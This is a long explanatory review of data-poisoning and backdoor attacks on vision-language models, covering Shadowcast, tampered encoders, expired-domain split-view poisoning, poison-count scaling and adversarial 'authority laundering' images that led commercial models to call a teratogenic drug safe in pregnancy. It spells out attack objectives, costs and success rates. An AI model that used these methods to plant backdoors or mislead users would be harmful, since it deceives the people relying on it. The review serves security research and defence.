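They use a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. At each step, they steer it to keep the original picture's subject while adding features of another picture that contains the trigger. They also steer it with a description of the triggered picture. The model redraws only the region that matters most to the subject, which avoids the specks that older methods often leave in the background. A victim model trained on the result learns to connect the trigger's features with the unchanged, truthful caption.

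The trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any picture. It works better than random noise or a plain patch because it already has a strong effect on how encoders represent pictures.

Guo and colleagues use "clean-label" more strictly than Xu and colleagues, who require only that the text match what a person sees. Guo and colleagues also require the attacker to keep a dataset's existing captions, so they class Shadowcast as a dirty-label attack. An attack that meets their definition suits someone who republishes a well-known dataset, because comparing the captions with the originals would show no changes.

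They tested the swap from people to dogs on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, all with about seven billion parameters. At a poison rate of 5 percent, it succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time when the models captioned pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The results were nearly the same on VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures. Five older clean-label methods, designed for classifiers, never exceeded 15 percent. Most backdoors with altered captions reached about 90 percent, so keeping the captions truthful reduced the success rate relatively little.

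The attacker didn't need to know which VLM the victim would train. Guo and colleagues prepared the pictures with CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, and the same method worked on all four VLMs. The models lost some accuracy on ordinary questions, with VQA v2 scores falling from 78.2 to 74.9 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 80.3 to 79.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL.

The amount of poison required is a larger obstacle for an attacker. The attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell to about 60 percent at a poison rate of 2 percent. An attacker would have to poison 60,000 pictures to reach 5 percent of Qwen3-VL's 1.2 million instruction examples. A small company that trains on one downloaded dataset is a more realistic victim, because the attacker might control the whole dataset.

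The false answers were fluent but absurd. One poisoned model described dogs sharing a meal at a dining table, and another reply described dogs riding horses. A sighted user would notice the error at once. An attacker who wanted to deceive people would swap things that are more alike, but success with people and dogs doesn't show how well every such swap would work.

### Choosing the false answer after training

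In most backdoors, the attacker must choose the false answer before poisoning the data. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* by teaching a model a general rule instead of one particular answer.

The researchers pasted a small picture into the corner of a larger one and replaced the caption with a description of the small picture. They repeated this with many different small pictures, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising one trigger and one text. Instead, it learned to ignore the main picture and describe whatever was in the corner.

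After training, the attacker chooses a new false description and finds or generates a picture that fits it. Because that picture would look suspicious in the corner, the attacker replaces it with a meaningless-looking patch or faint noise that the vision encoder represents in nearly the same way as the picture. The poisoned model then outputs the chosen description, even if that description was not in its training data.

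Lin and colleagues poisoned LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and MiniGPT-v2 using a clean set of 3,500 captioned pictures. They tested the models on Flickr8k and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs, with triggers and descriptions that they had left out of the training data. An automatic measure compared the meaning of each reply with that of the chosen description and counted a success if they were similar enough. The results on Flickr8k were:

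| Trigger in the corner | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible small picture | 92.0% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| Patch that looks meaningless | 87.7% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Faint noise, limit 16 out of 255 | 86.0% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Fainter noise, limit 8 out of 255 | 69.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% |

The visible picture is the weakest test of the backdoor because even an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.6 described it in 43 percent of cases. The patch and the noise are better tests. With either one, the unpoisoned model gave the chosen description in no more than 2 percent of cases, so nearly all of their effect came from the backdoor.

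For comparison, Lin and colleagues tested two older methods, TrojVLM, which they extended to several triggers, and MTAttack, which was designed for several. Both succeeded in at least 97 percent of cases with descriptions from the training data but in none with a new description. The new method, which uses a general rule, reached 92 percent on LLaVA-1.6 with the visible picture and 86 percent with the stronger noise.

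In a more realistic test, the researchers used an image generator to make a picture for each of 200 captions. They turned the pictures into triggers and added each one to 20 unrelated photographs. The patches produced the chosen description in 89 percent of cases, and the stronger noise did so in 84 percent. An attacker could therefore respond to a news event by writing a false description that day, without altering the model again.

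This backdoor is easier to find in the training data than the one in *CBV*, because the corner pictures are visible and the captions no longer describe the main picture. Lin and colleagues leave a version with truthful captions to future work. Their tests measured descriptions of whole pictures, so they don't show how reliably the attacker could produce an answer that fits a narrow question, such as what a warning light means.

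### Encoders that pass a backdoor on

An attacker can also plant the backdoor before anyone builds the VLM. Liu and Zhang did this by altering only the vision encoder. They started from a published encoder and trained it further on about 5,000 pictures, with two main goals:

f′(x + Δ) ≈ f(t)

f′(x) ≈ f(x)

The original encoder is f and the altered one is f′. The trigger Δ is a faint pattern, and t is a target picture the attacker chooses. The altered encoder should give any picture x nearly the same embeddings as the target when the trigger is added, and otherwise behave like the original.

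The attacker doesn't have to alter the language model. When it receives embeddings that represent a cat on a rug, it describes a cat on a rug as fluently as it would for a real photograph. It can also answer further questions consistently, because the embeddings contain the target image's colours and background as well as its main subject. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a bus at a stop as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. The older backdoors with fixed phrases couldn't produce this kind of answer.

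Liu and Zhang altered the encoders used by LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 and tested both VLMs on 10,000 pictures from five datasets. LLaVA-1.5 described the target in all cases, and MiniGPT-4 did so in 98 to 99 percent. On ordinary pictures, LLaVA-1.5's benchmark scores fell by only 1.4 points on average. With the trigger, its performance across eight benchmarks fell by a relative 77.6 percent. It answered 54 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, close to guessing, and about 15 percent of open questions.

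The same altered encoder worked at least as well in a larger LLaVA with 13 billion parameters, without further training by the attacker. A backdoor planted by poisoning one VLM's instruction data doesn't transfer this way, because it depends on that model's parameters. An attacker who alters the encoder doesn't need to know anything about the VLMs that developers will later build on it.

Both VLMs in the experiment keep the encoder frozen, which preserves the backdoor exactly. It is an open question whether a backdoor would survive if the developer trained the encoder further, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL, and the answer matters a good deal for current models. The attack also requires a developer to download the altered encoder, so developers who get the encoder directly from its original publisher are harder to target.

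### When a trigger reaches an ordinary user

For most of these backdoors, the attacker has to supply the picture, because a person asking an honest question won't add a secret pattern to their own photograph. The attacker might post a product photograph, a chart or a supposed news picture that contains the trigger, and wait for people to ask a VLM about it. The poisoned model gives them the false answer, though another model would probably give a correct one.

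An attacker who controls the picture could also try to mislead an untampered model, but a backdoor makes one pattern work reliably on any picture. Liu and Zhang tested a single, equally faint pattern on the original encoders. It produced the target description in 10 to 53 percent of cases on LLaVA-1.5, depending on the dataset, and in at most 3 percent on MiniGPT-4.

The user's own photograph can set off a backdoor if the trigger is an ordinary object. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) used physical objects as triggers for a VLM in a driving system, so nobody had to edit the camera's picture. Similar triggers have been studied in models that control robots. In *BadVLA* (2025), a red mug consistently set off the planted behaviour, while the robot's success on normal tasks stayed close to its usual level. *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes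 triggers such as a potted plant in the background or a person in a plaid shirt, partly because an attacker can't easily add a trigger word to someone else's request. In these robot studies, the planted behaviour is a wrong movement rather than a false answer.

Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, tested the idea on written answers. They chose a concept, such as a dog or a surfboard, and used a small classifier to score how strongly it appeared in each training picture. When the score passed a threshold, they planted a phrase in the accompanying text. They did not alter the pictures in training or in use, so the pixels contained no planted pattern to remove.

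On LLaVA-1.5, the planted phrase appeared in 95.8 to 100 percent of captions for pictures with the chosen concept, across three datasets. For questions about pictures, the success rate was 98.1 percent. The attack also lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 57.3 to 53.4. On BLIP-2, with uniforms as the trigger, raising the poison rate from 1 to 2 percent raised the success rate from 16.7 to 60 percent.

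The planted texts were again easy to notice, since the captions contained the phrase about a bad model and the planted answer to questions was "banana". The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary user's unaltered photograph can trigger a backdoor, but it does not show that the user would be fooled.

A common trigger object, such as a dog, reaches many users, but it will also appear in the developer's own tests, which may expose the problem. A rare object is less likely to be detected but reaches fewer users. The most useful trigger might be rare in general tests but common among the people the attacker wants to reach, such as one company's packaging or a particular model of medical device.

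A backdoor triggered by an object resembles the poisoning in *Shadowcast*, where a check engine light was enough to produce the false answer. The second attack by Shen and colleagues is even more similar, because it makes a model misname the object itself. They removed every training example that mentioned cats. During training, they attached an extra layer that represents concepts separately, and suppressed the concepts most closely linked to the word "cat". They then discarded the layer, which left the model with its normal structure and a tendency to identify cats as dogs or other animals.

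In captions by LLaVA-1.5, the word "cat" disappeared in 34.1 percent of the relevant cases on Flickr8k, 70.5 percent on Flickr30k and 98.9 percent on MSCOCO, the largest of the three datasets. This measure also counts captions that leave the cat out, but a closer analysis found that most of the errors were substitutions. The training data no longer mentioned cats, so a reviewer who searched it for false statements about them would find none.

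Both attacks require control over the training process, so they suit someone who publishes a finished model. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes a backdoor that also responds to the meaning of the input instead of a pixel pattern, but the attacker only has to poison the training data.

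## Could an attacker get poisoned data into a model that people use?

In nearly all the experiments above, the researchers added the poison to the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to get it there without the developer's help. They could plant it in web pages where developers collect captioned images, public fine-tuning datasets, preference data contributed by outsiders, or pretrained model components that developers download.

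### Buying old web addresses

Research on the web route began with vision encoders. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained models like CLIP on 3 million pairs of pictures and captions from the web. Three poisoned pairs made the model give one particular picture the wrong label the attacker wanted in 40 percent of trials. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01 percent of the data, they planted a backdoor that worked about half the time on any picture with a small patch in the corner. Earlier clean-label backdoors in ordinary classifiers had required poisoning about 1 percent of the data. Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker could get pictures into the dataset.

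Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could get poisoned data into a model's training set. Most large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because the pictures themselves would take up too much storage and may be under copyright. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them. An attacker who buys one can put a different picture at the old address, and the developer's software will pair it with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compiler and the developer see different pictures.

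They checked every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and later looked up what the expired ones cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 or 75,000 pictures. With $1,000, the attacker could have bought considerably more:

| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Pictures for $1,000 (at least) |
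|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

COYO-700M was vulnerable to poisoning when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of its domains had lapsed by then.

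This attack only reaches developers who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether anyone still did, the researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, without returning any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. The owner of a domain can't change the captions in the list, so they looked for addresses whose captions already contained the label they wanted the model to assign. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. It misclassified the chosen picture in 60 percent of cases. Each attack targeted a single picture, so the effect is much narrower than making a model call every check engine light a fuel light.

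Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six adopted integrity checks, publishing a digital fingerprint of each original picture so that developers can reject any picture that has changed. The researchers also added support for these checks to the most widely used download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper, including the image-text collections MMC4 and OBELISC, have no fingerprints for their pictures. Strict checks also reject harmless changes, such as when a website resizes or re-encodes a picture. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million pictures had changed noticeably, so a developer who accepted only exact copies would have lost all of those.

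An attacker could exploit Wikipedia in a similar way. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a regular schedule, and developers train models on these copies. A false edit made just before a page is copied stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later.

### Datasets and parts from strangers

An attacker can target a later stage of training by publishing a dataset, as Guo and colleagues assume in their backdoor attack. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and training data, hosts more than 100,000 datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or open communities for instruction data, which they find hard to vet.

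An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset has to get it noticed, and few developers will pick an unknown dataset over an established one. Contributing to a popular collection may be more effective, because developers reuse such collections for years, as they have with the one used to train LLaVA-1.5.

Contributed preference data, which made up most of Keye-VL's preference set, carries the same risk. *DPOison-VL* shows the effect of a few hundred poisoned pairs in such a set, but it added them directly and didn't test whether an outsider could get them accepted.

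An attacker can avoid this difficulty by tampering with a part that developers download, since a tampered encoder like the one Liu and Zhang made already contains the backdoor. The four most popular models on Hugging Face had more than 250 million combined downloads when Fendley and colleagues wrote their review. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on the connector. Fifty poisoned examples and 450 clean ones were enough to create a backdoor that worked at least 99.5 percent of the time when the trigger was in the same medium as in training, such as an image. However, a tampered connector would spread less widely than a tampered encoder because developers usually make their own connectors.

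### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Xu and colleagues succeeded with 50 poisoned pairs among 3,500 clean ones, or about 1.4 percent. If an attack needs that same share to work on larger datasets, an attacker would have to add about 9,500 poisoned pairs to the 665,000 examples of LLaVA-1.5, or about 17,000 to Qwen3-VL's 1.2 million. Somebody would probably notice that many pictures of fuel lights. But 50 pairs would still be enough if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share.

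The best evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, comes from text-only models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers tried to plant a simple backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

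The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

A backdoor may behave this way because its trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, so adding more clean text doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poison about the trigger. The poisoning in *Shadowcast* has no trigger, and correctly described pictures of engine lights work against it, so its success may depend on the number of poisoned pictures relative to clean pictures of the same subject. A dataset of a million examples could contain only a handful of engine lights, and the attacker would then have few clean pictures to outweigh. The text experiments can't settle this, because they tested only backdoors.

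Carlini and Terzis ran the closest test with pictures. They put 300 poisoned picture-text pairs into datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and their backdoor worked equally well at every size. With 75 poisoned pairs, it worked in datasets of up to a million pairs but was weaker in larger ones. A backdoor seems to need a minimum number of poisoned pairs, and that number may rise somewhat as the dataset grows. They too tested a backdoor, and their model was an encoder that matches pictures with text, so it couldn't write answers.

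Experiments on VLMs that do write answers give a mixed picture:

- In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three image backdoors failed completely on LLaVA when the poison rate fell to 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, the backdoor could still take hold.
- *BackdoorVLM* found that image triggers which performed poorly on LLaVA-1.5 at about 1 percent all worked reliably at about 5 percent.
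- In *Phantasia*, tripling the poisoned samples from 1,000 to 3,000 raised success on visual questions only from 73.07 to 73.27 percent.
- *ImgTrojan* (2024) reports that a single poisoned image among 10,000 training samples greatly weakened LLaVA-1.5's safeguards against harmful requests.

The complete failure at 0.1 percent could have come from the smaller share of poison or from the smaller number of poisoned examples, because the researchers reduced both together. None of these four studies kept the number fixed while adding clean data. A VLM experiment that did so would test much more directly whether the share matters.

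### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding more clean data makes the poison stronger. This contradicts an assumption behind both views, that more clean data either weakens the poison or leaves it unchanged.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a second copy of the model can learn behaviors from such data through faint statistical traces. When they trained the copy on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the copy answered 72 percent of ordinary questions in German when the name Michael appeared, and none otherwise. Training for longer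 on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

In the poisoned data, the task and the name always occur together, so nothing tells the model which of them goes with German. The clean lists have the same task without the name and without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

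L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, if the clean data is unrelated to the poison, to 1, if it is the same apart from the trigger. The constants a and c stand for the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, which gives these results:

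| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

In the experiments, the German answers disappeared when general instruction data replaced the clean lists. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor.

Nearly all of these experiments used small text-only models. The exception used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and the network classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled training pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

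The result matters for how developers vet contributed data, although Clarke and colleagues didn't test a VLM. A developer might train a test model on a new dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and then mix the dataset with similar clean data that brings out the backdoor. But the effect depends on a trigger, so it gives no reason to think that clean pictures of engine lights would help an attack like *Shadowcast*.

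### Captions from a model that has misread the picture

Developers increasingly train models on pictures captioned by another model. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, looked up how the makers of 13 image generators obtained their captions. Three disclosed nothing useful. Among the others, every generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 was trained on captions written by a VLM, and every developer except OpenAI and Google used a VLM that anyone can download.

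Rewriting captions removes planted false ones, but an attacker can instead target the VLM that writes the new captions. Wu and colleagues altered photographs slightly, changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, so that the VLM's encoder represented them similarly to pictures of something else. The VLM then writes a caption about a cat for a picture that a person would see as a statue. This mismatched pair enters the training set even though the attacker supplied only the picture.

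The researchers tested LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, three open VLMs that developers have used for captioning. The altered pictures produced the intended false caption 71 to 73 percent of the time on one collection of photographs and 89 to 93 percent on another. On commercial services, whose inner workings they couldn't inspect, the rate was 42 percent for Microsoft's and 45 percent for Google's.

The researchers then trained image generators on the results. After training on 125 miscaptioned pictures per subject, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the requested subject in 88 to 98 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the clean model. A request for a cow could produce sunflowers. Even 25 pictures per subject raised the failure rate to 58 percent. When Microsoft's and Google's commercial services wrote the captions, the rates were 82 and 73 percent. These figures cover only the second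 half of the attack, because the researchers poisoned the training data only with pictures that had already misled the captioning model. They also poisoned 25 subjects at once, so a quarter of the 12,500 training pairs were false, a far larger share than an attacker could expect to place in a large dataset.

Wu and colleagues tested image generators and didn't train a VLM on the false captions, but VLM developers such as Kuaishou use the same method. Whether the poison would also affect a new VLM probably depends on that model's encoder. Suppose an altered picture of an engine light is captioned "a low fuel light". If the new VLM's encoder also places the picture among fuel lights, the caption matches and the VLM learns nothing false. If the encoder correctly places it among engine lights, the VLM learns the wrong name for them. An encoder that resists the alteration could therefore make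 the VLM more vulnerable to the false caption.

### Filters, later training and closed pipelines

There are good reasons to doubt that poisoned data from these routes would survive until the model reaches the public. Many developers discard pictures that don't fit their captions, which works against split-view poisoning because that attack leaves a new picture beside an old caption. Developers have to check after downloading the pictures, since a check made years earlier by the dataset's compiler can't detect a later swap. Wu and colleagues found that such a filter also removed all of their miscaptioned pairs, along with 5 percent of the good ones. When they redesigned the pictures to evade the filter, however, it removed only 6 percent of them.

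Removing duplicates helps if the attacker repeats one picture with many captions, as Carlini and Terzis did to target a single image. They point out that deduplication tools are designed to clean up accidental noise, so an attacker can get past them by varying the copies slightly.

Later training could also weaken or remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they didn't test whether any would survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, again with text-only models. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and then put the models through clean instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, a trigger made of ordinary text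 still produced the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts. A trigger made of rare characters did so for only 10.5 percent. Clean training may therefore not remove a backdoor, and its effect varies greatly with the backdoor's design. Hu, Hu and colleagues also used far more poison than Souly and colleagues, about 100 million tokens compared with some 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents.

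None of the studies described here tests whether poisoned pictures from the web can affect a complete VLM's answers to users through its training. Both Carlini papers go no further than the encoder or a simple classifier built on it.

Finally, an outsider can't see which data a company uses, how it filters the data or which encoder it starts from. That makes the attack hard to plan and impossible to rehearse exactly. But commercial models still learn from enormous amounts of web data, so poisoned pictures could still get in. An attacker would need a million pictures to reach 0.01 percent of the 10 billion used to train SigLIP 2, while 300 pictures would be 0.000003 percent. The experiment with 300 poisoned pairs used at most 3 million pairs in total, far fewer than a commercial encoder learns from.

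### The record of real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. They found one in CC-3M, but its new owner was a domain trader whose site returned an advertisement for every picture requested. They found none in LAION-400M, where they compared the original data with downloads from April and August 2022. They wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

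That search covered two datasets, one method of attack and a period that ended in 2022, so it couldn't have found poisoned instruction data or a tampered encoder. The other studies discussed here don't document a poisoned VLM in public use either, and their researchers made the poisoned models themselves. Briglia and colleagues cite a suspected supply-chain incident in March 2026 at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to language models. Attackers do target the tools around AI models, but this incident wasn't a case of poisoned training data.

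The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a user who noticed a planted mistake would most likely assume it was an ordinary hallucination.

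## Can a doctored image mislead a model that was trained on clean data?

An attacker who can't get doctored pictures into a training set can put one online and wait for people to ask a VLM about it. Even if the model learned only from accurate data and the user asks an ordinary question, the answer will describe something that isn't in the picture.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested doctored images on six widely used models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. They call the attack "authority laundering" because a system that people trust presents, as its own judgment, a falsehood that few would accept from a stranger.

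### A truthful answer about the wrong picture

One of their pictures shows a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. They altered the picture so that models would identify the product as Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. A user who asks whether the product is safe during pregnancy could then be told "yes", which is correct for Natalben but dangerous for Roaccutane. Because the model hasn't broken a rule or obeyed a hidden instruction, training it to be more honest or to refuse harmful requests would make no difference.

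Zhang and colleagues describe three parties to the attack. The adversary alters the picture and sometimes also words the question, the model answers, and the observer relies on the exchange. The observer is usually the person who asked the question, but may be someone who only reads the answer. The attack succeeds if the reply serves the adversary's purpose and the observer notices nothing wrong with the picture or the conversation.

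To find the limits of such attacks, the researchers imagine an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives, which they call a perception oracle. The oracle can show people one picture and the model another, and the model then answers honestly about the picture it received. A doctored image can at best achieve the same effect, so no attack of this kind can do anything the oracle can't.

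For example, suppose people see a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, but the model processes the image as a photograph of Elon Musk. If someone asks who died, a model that can check the news has no basis for naming Musk, and Grok rejected the story. But if someone asks "who is it?", Grok correctly answers "Elon Musk", and a reader who sees the headline above that answer may take it as confirmation.

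The second version depends on the wording of the question, so the attacker has to be the one who asks it. That is easy on the social network X, where people publicly ask Grok to check pictures. The victims are then the people who read the exchange.

### Why alterations carry over to closed models

An attacker can't inspect the encoder inside GPT 5.4 or Grok. Zhang and colleagues used several public versions of CLIP as stand-ins and looked for a picture x that solves this problem:

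maximise sim(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + sim(f₂(x), f₂(t)) + … subject to ‖x − s‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the public encoders, s is the picture people see, and t is the target the model should perceive. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. In most tests ε was 8 out of 255, the same limit as in *Shadowcast*. The search is much like feature collision, except that the finished picture goes to a user instead of into a training set. Since CLIP embeds text as well as pictures, the target can also be a phrase.

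Adding up the similarities favours alterations that work on all the encoders. Suppose there are two encoders. One alteration reaches a similarity of 0.95 on the first but only 0.30 on the second, for a total of 1.25. Another reaches 0.75 on both, for a total of 1.50. The search selects the second alteration, which is also more likely to work on a third encoder that the attacker has never seen.

The researchers used a basic method, first proposed in 2016, to show how little an attacker needs. One of their experiments suggests why it works so well. They altered a random image toward the text "Elon Musk is smoking", and the result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. The alteration seems to draw the target faintly into the picture instead of exploiting a quirk of one network, so other models can pick it up too.

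How the stand-in encoder was trained also affects how well alterations carry over to other models. In *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024), alterations carried over much better when they were made with encoders that had learned to match pictures with text than with encoders of the same design that had learned only to classify pictures. The researchers suspect that the enormous web datasets and the matching task both contribute. By contrast, *VEAttack* (2025) found that alterations made with the encoders of two VLMs, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, rarely worked on other models, apparently because those encoders arrange their embeddings differently.

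Changing pixels also helps the attacker because every model takes them as input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), changes to pixels carried over between image classifiers, but changes made directly to a network's internal numbers hardly did.

If a developer uses a public encoder unchanged, the attacker doesn't need a stand-in. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates close to 100 percent for attacks that tried to make LLaVA, with its original CLIP encoder, produce a chosen caption.

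### Historical photographs and famous faces

Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and altered them toward the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic, for a total of 40 trials per model.

In a second test, they used photographs of ten public figures, such as Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Donald Trump, and altered each photograph toward each of the other nine people. They asked four models who was in each of the resulting 90 pictures. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people in pictures.

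| Model | Historical photographs called fake | Intended wrong name given | Right name missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

The Gemini figures come from two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the historical photographs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the faces. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the false answer at least once.

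The result for the historical photographs has a weakness, however, because the alteration leaves some visible noise. A model may answer "fake" because it detects that noise, not because it interprets the image as "fake news". ChatGPT replied that the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic", which was true of that copy. Altering the same photographs toward something unrelated, such as a teapot, would have helped separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test. Either way, a user who wants to know whether the event happened gets a misleading answer.

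The identity test doesn't have this problem, because noise alone wouldn't make a model output "Jackie Chan". It shows that hiding a person's identity is much easier than making the model mistake them for a chosen person. Gemini failed to give the right name in 84 percent of cases but gave the intended one in only 22 percent, so it usually gave neither. Swaps between people of the same gender worked more often, but a sample of ten people is too small to show why.

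The alteration can also mislead the search engines that a careful user might use to check a picture. Google's reverse image search recognised an ordinary photograph of Trump, but returned results about Musk after the researchers altered the photograph to be mistaken for him. For an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy, Google, Bing and Yandex all returned only generic results. These are single examples, but they suggest that a model with access to image search could find false support for its own mistake.

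### Medicines, mushrooms and watches

Five of the six models told the user that the drug in the altered image of Roaccutane was safe during pregnancy, each in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. The researchers also altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller that doctors generally consider safe in pregnancy, so that models would mistake it for Roaccutane. Grok then warned that the drug could severely harm the baby.

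They also staged a conversation in which one user recommended foraged mushrooms for soup and posted a picture of a death cap, the species behind most fatal mushroom poisonings. The picture was altered to make the mushroom resemble an edible oyster mushroom. When another user asked Grok about the recommendation, Grok endorsed it. Grok also mistook a pufferfish for a rockfish, recommended cooking it, and supplied a recipe.

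The shopping examples are less dangerous, but the motive is more obvious. The researchers showed the models pictures of a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock and asked which to buy. With ordinary pictures, every model chose the G-Shock. Every model chose the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its picture so that the models would mistake it for a $10,000 Rolex. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in assistant, recommended a candy watch from a simulated page of Amazon results. The researchers had altered the candy watch's picture to pass for an Apple Watch.

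A seller can also harm a competitor by altering the picture of the competitor's product. All six models initially preferred an Apple Watch to a Samsung watch. The researchers then changed pixel values in the Apple Watch picture by only 4 out of 255 to make it look to the models like a toy candy watch, and most of the models switched to the Samsung.

Each of these cases uses one picture or one pair of pictures, so they show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works on pictures of medicines or watches in general.

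### What can give the attack away

Visible text makes the attack harder because the models read well. For the medicine boxes, the researchers had to raise the limit to 32 out of 255, about an eighth of the full range, and even then replies often mentioned the words on the box.

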